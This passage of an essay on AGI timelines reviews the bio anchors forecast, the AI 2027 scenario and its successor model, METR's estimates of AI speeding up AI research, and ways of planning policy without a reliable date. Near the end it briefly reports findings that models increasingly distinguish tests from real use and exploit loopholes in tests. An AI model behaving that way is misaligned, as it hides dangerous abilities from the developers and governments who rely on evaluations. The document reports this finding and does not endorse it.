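Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. She came close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithmic progress of 30 per cent a year, while Crox's figure, from Epoch AI, was 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

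Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the threshold at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At constant rates, correcting each error separately gives these waits:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Only growth in compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
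| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies because she expected growth to slow. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who also developed the semi-informative priors, added AI's help with research to her model and got 2043. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that matching AlexNet's 2012 performance took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise directly for something nobody has built. But even the study's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been much too low. Alexander attributes this to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet had become easy and had few savings left to find, while the most advanced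 models still had plenty of room to improve. The threefold rate is disputed, because small-scale experiments have found much slower progress.

Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this at the time, though his main objection was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important rates. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

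A commenter on Alexander's article suggested that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available, so she had little freedom to choose another rate. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that a reasonable person could have got quite different dates from the model, though not that Cotra adjusted it to fit a conclusion.

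### Does the brain's computing power bear on the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method because, in his view, the brain's computing power has no bearing on when researchers will learn to build a mind by other means. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aviation, where steady improvement would not describe the change between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when engineers could.

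Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes a specific example of the problem found by another reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on how other machines compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

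This is a good objection to the estimate, but it matters less for the date. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 300-fold error shifts the date by about two and a half years. Alexander also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that no amount of compute may be enough for AGI without a new idea. Progress since 2020 has mostly come from scaling and improving existing methods, as Cotra assumed, but this doesn't confirm that she put the threshold for AGI in the right place. Yudkowsky was right that her forecast was too late. He expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

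### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence. The scenario draws on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. The team chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year. Their medians were later because they thought long delays were more plausible than a much earlier arrival. In Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo's median for rapid self-improvement by AI was 2028. The team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland's median was 2030 because he added time for mistakes in the model that he could not identify.

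The model extrapolated METR's time horizons, and critics objected most to its assumption that the doublings might keep getting faster. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether it starts at one minute or one day. In a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that the model was badly constructed, and a commenter added that it would not persuade anyone who did not already expect rapid self-improvement. The model's defenders can reply that the trend must bend upward at some point if AGI would have no limit on the length of its tasks. That is a reason to expect faster doublings eventually, but not at any particular time. The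 scenario's team accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change how they described the model.

They published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate), and finally improves itself rapidly. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, and the second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The third is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than AGI as defined here.

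By then the forecasters had moved their dates later, but in 2026 they moved them earlier again. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from a judgement by Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project reported that he had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

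In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level required at 20. The gap is then (20 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

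| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The biggest disagreement is over how much AI speeds up work today, which researchers can already measure. METR thought its own estimates of a 1.04 to 1.2 times speedup were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees may have overestimated the speedup.

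Kokotajlo found it encouraging that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### Grading the scenario

The scenario is detailed enough to check against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July and to a range of 70 to 90 per cent in August. Todd gives the same range, which he took from their August update rather than estimating it independently.

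The results behind these averages varied widely. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 per cent on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, up from 72, but the best reached only 74.5. Time horizons grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model, but only 66 per cent as fast as in the team's published graph. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error. Revenue was higher than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

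A critic objected that the 65 per cent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's measured help to software researchers was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that revenue, which is also evidence of real usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI valuable, but it is an indirect measure of whether AI can do research.

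The team also used the grades to revise the scenario's dates. It had placed full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, automation would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027. At 75 per cent, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Both dates assume that the pace stays the same. But the scenario reaches superintelligence within a year of automating coding because AI accelerates AI research, and predictions about 2025 could hardly test that acceleration.

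### When AI does AI research

Forecasts become much more sensitive to small errors once AI contributes substantially to its own improvement. Let *A* be the quality of AI's algorithms and *E* the amount of research effort. A simple growth equation is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^*a* / *A*^*b*

where *c* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *b* measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, *E* grows as companies hire. If AI does it, better algorithms also mean more research effort. In the simplest case *E* is proportional to *A*, and with a suitable *c* the growth rate becomes

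*c* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Progress speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, the first doubling of *A* takes four months, and the growth rate adjusts after each doubling. Two similar values of *b* then give very different futures:

| Total time for | *b* = 0.4 | *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 7.7 months | 8.3 months |
| 10 doublings | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
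| 20 doublings | 3.7 years | 14 years |
| 30 doublings | 4.4 years | 33 years |

In the first case, the doublings get faster, and infinitely many of them would fit into five years. In the second, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the thirtieth takes two and a half years. After two doublings, the cases are less than three weeks apart, a difference that no existing measure of AI could detect. It might not be possible to tell them apart from the data until the faster case is already well under way.

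Real growth can't reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn it into an S-shaped curve well before then, but nobody knows at what point the frictions would start to dominate. They warn that under this kind of growth, uncertainty widens so fast that a median date may be of little use to decision-makers.

### How much research AI is doing now

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration in the next year.

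Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

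Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labour would have to be roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, with wide uncertainty. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's employees informally report a figure of about 12.

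METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), reports a smaller figure for a narrower question. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures only the gain from the older model to the newer one, on a single task where progress is easy to check.

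Faster coding may speed up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding, because other work can become the bottleneck. LessWrong users discussed this in response to an estimate by Thomas Kwa of METR. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed up the other half, coding ten times faster makes the whole job only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

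Epoch AI has studied what that other half might contain by giving models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 per cent in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

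Both sets of findings can be right if AI now does much of the coding and testing while people still choose the questions. The AI Futures Model treats these as separate stages for that reason. The evidence on how well AI can choose questions conflicts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch's tasks need more judgement, and its results suggest that people will remain a bottleneck for longer. AI has also proved famous conjectures, so it can produce new results once somebody has stated the problem.

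### What the models add to the trends

METR's assessment also tested the AI Futures Model. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the assessment implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong.

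The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 and got a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it treats an uncertain estimate as exact and relies on the few matching runs from a model that had just been badly wrong. The team's own forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

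All of their recent forecasts estimate when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically possible, so a government that restricted training would not prove the forecasts wrong. In Popper's terms, this makes them closer to technological predictions than to prophecies.

The choice of inputs usually matters more than the model's complexity. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and much the same data, then each adjusted the results by judgement. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90 per cent until October 2070. In the biological anchors model, correcting a few growth rates moved the date by more than a decade.

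Unlike a trend line, a model combines a rate with a threshold and can include feedback. It also lets other people find the source of a mistake. Critics could trace most of Cotra's error to one rate and recalculate the date, which they could not have done if she had only said "2053". Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely test influential models by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with results. For the newest models, the most useful quantities to check would be present uplift and how quickly new improvements get harder to find, because modest errors in either can move the date by years.

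## Planning without a reliable date

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but the dates by which each was 90 per cent confident of an Automated Coder were forty years apart. Governments and companies have to decide what to do before such forecasters agree. Some people conclude that there is no need to prepare for AGI yet, because nobody can say when it will arrive.

### Does an unpredictable date leave more time?

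Suppose AGI is ten years away on average, and a country needs five years to prepare for it by training inspectors, passing laws and securing its data centres. A country that starts today will be too late only if AGI arrives within five years. In the model of randomly arriving breakthroughs, the chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, if AGI needs one breakthrough, and about 0.1 per cent if it needs 25 small steps.

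| Breakthroughs needed | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in two years | AGI takes over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 26% | 41% | 9% |
| 5 | 11% | 27% | 3% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 5% | Under 0.01% |

The average wait is ten years in every row, so the differences come only from how predictable the date is. An unpredictable date makes AGI more likely to arrive before the country is ready, contrary to the assumption behind the argument for waiting. It also makes a very long wait more likely. The country might then spend fifteen years or more maintaining measures it did not yet need, or find that it had designed them for a kind of AI that nobody built.

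The country could delay for two years at little risk if AGI requires 25 steps, and it could count the steps as researchers completed them. If AGI requires a single breakthrough, the first year of delay adds about six percentage points to the risk, and nothing during that year shows whether the breakthrough is close.

These figures depend on the assumed average wait. If one breakthrough is missing and that average is 50 years, the chance of being too late falls to about 10 per cent, but a government might still want to insure against it.

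Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would change, that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either, and that society should therefore "take the plunge". Alexander replies that astronomers who saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth would have no idea what was going to happen, but would not conclude that the ship was harmless.

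Cowen also made a better point: describing how everything could collapse is easier than describing how it could hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimistic. That is a good reason to discount vivid stories of disaster, though it doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent, does not work either. Someone who applied it to both "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2040" would be giving AGI no chance of arriving between those dates.

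### Plans that work for many dates

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have studied decisions of this kind for decades. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, 2003) defines "deep uncertainty" as when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant causes work, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AGI meets all three conditions.

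Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert and his co-authors start with a plan instead. They simulate how it would perform in hundreds or even millions of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. They want a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures, even if it is seldom the best.

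One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. This table gives invented total costs, in billions of dollars, for three ways of preparing for AGI:

| Plan | AGI in 6 years | AGI in 12 years | AGI in 40 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lay the groundwork, finish on a signal | 60 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
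| Wait | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The largest regret is smallest under the plan with a signal, and the planner can work this out without assigning a probability to any of the dates. But the planner must still decide which futures to include. Without the six-year column, the largest regret from waiting falls to 10, and waiting becomes the best choice. Someone who is sure that AGI cannot come soon will therefore choose a different plan from someone who is not sure.

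RAND's researchers have tested the method on real decisions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes their work for a Southern California water agency whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. They ran the plan through 200 cases with different assumptions about rainfall, the cost of imported water and other uncertainties. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. These failures happened only when less rain fell, less of it reached underground reserves and climate change had a larger effect on imports, all at once.

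The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set limit, and take corrective action if it had. This cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. Extra early spending on recycling and storage lowered it further to 25, so nearly all the improvement came from monitoring and adjusting.

AGI would be harder to manage this way. Water shortages usually develop over years, the agency can measure them, and its managers know several remedies. If AGI depends on one unexpected breakthrough, planners may have no growing gap to measure. No one has a reliable model of how much a given safety measure would reduce the harm, so planners would also have to guess many of the numbers a simulation needs.

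The method can still show whether an uncertainty affects a decision. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of a very large attack and how much compensation a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. The agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Planners can use the same method to check whether a decision about AI would change if AGI came in 2030 instead of 2045.

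### What RAND recommends for AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply this approach in their review of AGI forecasting. They point out that military planners prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend using AGI forecasts similarly, as a source of scenarios to prepare for. They separate policies that are worthwhile on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, from those that depend on the timeline. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

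They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action:

| Area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous ability, even before its release |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Jobs and retraining | When economic data show an effect, using systems built in advance |

For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think building testing capacity too early would do much less harm than having none when a dangerous ability appears. For jobs, they would generally wait for data but warn that governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. If AI took over many kinds of mental work at once, workers might also have no comparable new jobs to retrain for.

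The review gives two examples of events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away. One is an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both need a more exact definition. If "several weeks" means 80 hours of skilled work and a 50 per cent success rate is enough, METR's latest figure of 27 hours would have to grow about threefold, which would happen around May 2027 at the recent rate of progress or October 2027 at the older, slower rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, which models typically reach only on tasks about five times shorter, the dates would be early 2028 and early 2029. If a government adopted this trigger without specifying a success rate, its advisers could disagree for well over a year about whether it had been met.

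The trigger for AI research is vaguer still. One could reasonably say that AI already does more than half of the work at some companies if work is measured in lines of code, but far less if it is measured in decisions about what to investigate. Outsiders have little way to check, since AI companies hold most of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard measurements they could share, but acknowledge that no company wants to be first to publish figures that might help competitors or attract regulators.

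The review recommends against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because people cannot specify the right thresholds in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. But that history could equally support automatic triggers, because if governments did little after earlier milestones, a trigger that commits them only to reconsider their policies may not achieve much either.

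### Would there be a warning?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people who plan to act when AGI is clearly close will never get a signal that they all accept. He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people fail to act mostly because they fear looking foolish. People leave when a fire alarm rings, even though it may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

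He gave several reasons why AGI would have no such alarm. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both misjudged their own fields a few years before succeeding, and people who knew less about the leading project would do worse. Researchers also tend to judge the difficulty of AGI by their present tools, although a machine learning student could often do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. Finally, an achievement may show that AI has advanced or that the task required less general intelligence than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but more about how far a computer could get at chess without general intelligence.

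Yudkowsky also described a conference panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other a high score on a test of common-sense language. He reasoned that anyone confident about the next ten years should have had answers ready about the next two.

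Some of his expectations have proved wrong. He thought that the heads of major research groups would still be dismissing concern about AGI when it was almost complete, and that nearly everyone would be embarrassed to call it close. But Hassabis now puts it two to three years away, and Brockman believes that OpenAI has already built it. Governments also discuss the possibility openly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, treats it as plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

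Yudkowsky's main prediction, that no sign would settle the matter before AGI itself, has held up better. He expected sceptics to point out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. By spring 2026 AI systems conversed fluently, yet the median expert on the LEAP panel still expected AGI around 2050. That November a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this did not settle the matter either, and sceptics now point to memory, originality and judgement instead. The evidence so far fits both Yudkowsky's view that people will explain away any sign and the sceptics' view that the earlier tests left out something AGI needs.

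People can act on a signal that not everyone accepts if they have agreed beforehand how to respond. One commenter on the essay observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools make children practise. Governments could hold similar drills, even for a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Another commenter suggested asking anyone who proposes an alarm how much warning it would give.

That second suggestion shows that any trigger may come too late. Measured trends have been useful for forecasts a year or two ahead, so a trigger based on them might give about that much warning. A country that needs five years to prepare could not wait for it. If the work can be divided, the country could do the slowest three years of it now and leave the last two until the trigger. Even that would fail if AGI depends on a single sudden breakthrough.

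AI systems may also make the signals less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A government that plans to act only when a test shows such an ability would not act if the test missed it.

### The cost of acting too early

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists shows the harm a false alarm can do. If hospitals had followed it, they would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train. Sarma and colleagues list similar dangers in regulating AI too early. Large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones. Restrictions may also block defensive uses of AI or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They add that planners who consider only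 the worst outcomes can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early have little evidence and may choose measures that do not work. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition adds that ineffective early measures can become entrenched. The 2025 report describes two partial solutions that companies and governments are developing. One is to prepare safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second makes developers bear the consequences of missing evidence, so it protects the public better against surprises but delays more harmless products.

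*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that severe harms must be addressed before the evidence is conclusive. It defers some other risks, because safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how the dangerous ability will arise, and because some worries may turn out to be unfounded. Deferring these risks relies on safety research speeding up alongside AI progress, so that researchers foresee them in time. That is reasonable if AI improves in many small steps, but much less reasonable if an important ability appears suddenly.

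Planners can also limit the harm from a false alarm in advance. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) proposes a "safety valve" for climate policy that ensures emissions fall but stops the reductions from becoming too expensive. An AI regulation could similarly expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and reject using probabilities for decisions of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. They think AI risk has neither, so published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

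Their objection applies to the 39 per cent in the example above, which is only as reliable as the assumed average and number of breakthroughs. The comparison between the rows still holds, because it shows how predictability affects the risk for any true average longer than the preparation time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that more observation can resolve from uncertainty about how events will unfold. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement is likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. The date of AGI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Research could show how many abilities AI still lacks, but if one of them needs a chance discovery, more forecasting research would not reveal when that discovery will come.

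They recommend resilience instead of forecasting, meaning measures taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of these, such as protections for whistleblowers, reporting of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. But they also favour openly released models and competition among developers, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, so their approach still depends on a judgement about where AI is heading.

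The Knight Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* opposes measures such as restricting which models companies may release. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections: such measures restrict people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These are serious drawbacks, and they affect people even if AGI never arrives. However, the essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If they remain reluctant, resilience will not be available as an alternative when a crisis comes.

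David Deutsch reaches a similar position from his belief that nobody can foresee new knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that because many future problems will be unexpected, societies should build up the knowledge, wealth and habit of criticism they need to find and correct any kind of error. This avoids wasting resources on preparing for the wrong AI. But a society can correct an error only if it survives and has time to respond. Wealth also doesn't produce trained inspectors on demand, just as a rich country without a vaccine factory can't make vaccines the week it needs them. Deutsch's approach is therefore more convincing for mistakes that people can reverse than for an AI system that they could not switch off.

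### Which decisions need a date

People with very different expectations have agreed on some measures. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another member of the *AI 2027* team. According to the article's abstract, they still disagreed fundamentally about AI's long-term course, but their near-term policy priorities largely converged.

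Governments can prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive, though they may need a rough probability. *Radical Optionality*, published by the legal research organisation LawAI, argues that governments should build up their ability to respond before anyone knows how AI will develop. The argument is meant to hold across many scenarios, but it assumes a real possibility of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and someone who thought that virtually impossible would have little reason to hurry.

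Planners often do not need a precise probability. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years. The laboratory is worth building if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is above 2 per cent. One forecaster may put the chance at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but either estimate justifies building it.

Other decisions depend heavily on timing. A government that wants computer chips for safety research has a reason to wait, because compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same money buys about 2.25 times as much computation after two years. Inspectors do not get cheaper in this way, and those hired early gain experience, so the government could sensibly hire them now and buy most of the chips later.

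Someone choosing a career also needs at least a range of dates, since years of training may be worthwhile if AGI is 30 years away but not if it is five. The choice is easier if the training would be useful in several kinds of work.

Timing may matter more for a temporary halt to AI development than for any other decision. Suppose governments could make companies stop for only one year. If they called the halt a decade before AGI, researchers would spend the year studying systems unlike the ones that mattered, and companies would be less willing to stop again. If they waited until they were certain AGI was near, it might already exist. Accurate measurements of what the newest systems can do and how fast they are improving could help governments choose the year, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045 would be of little help.
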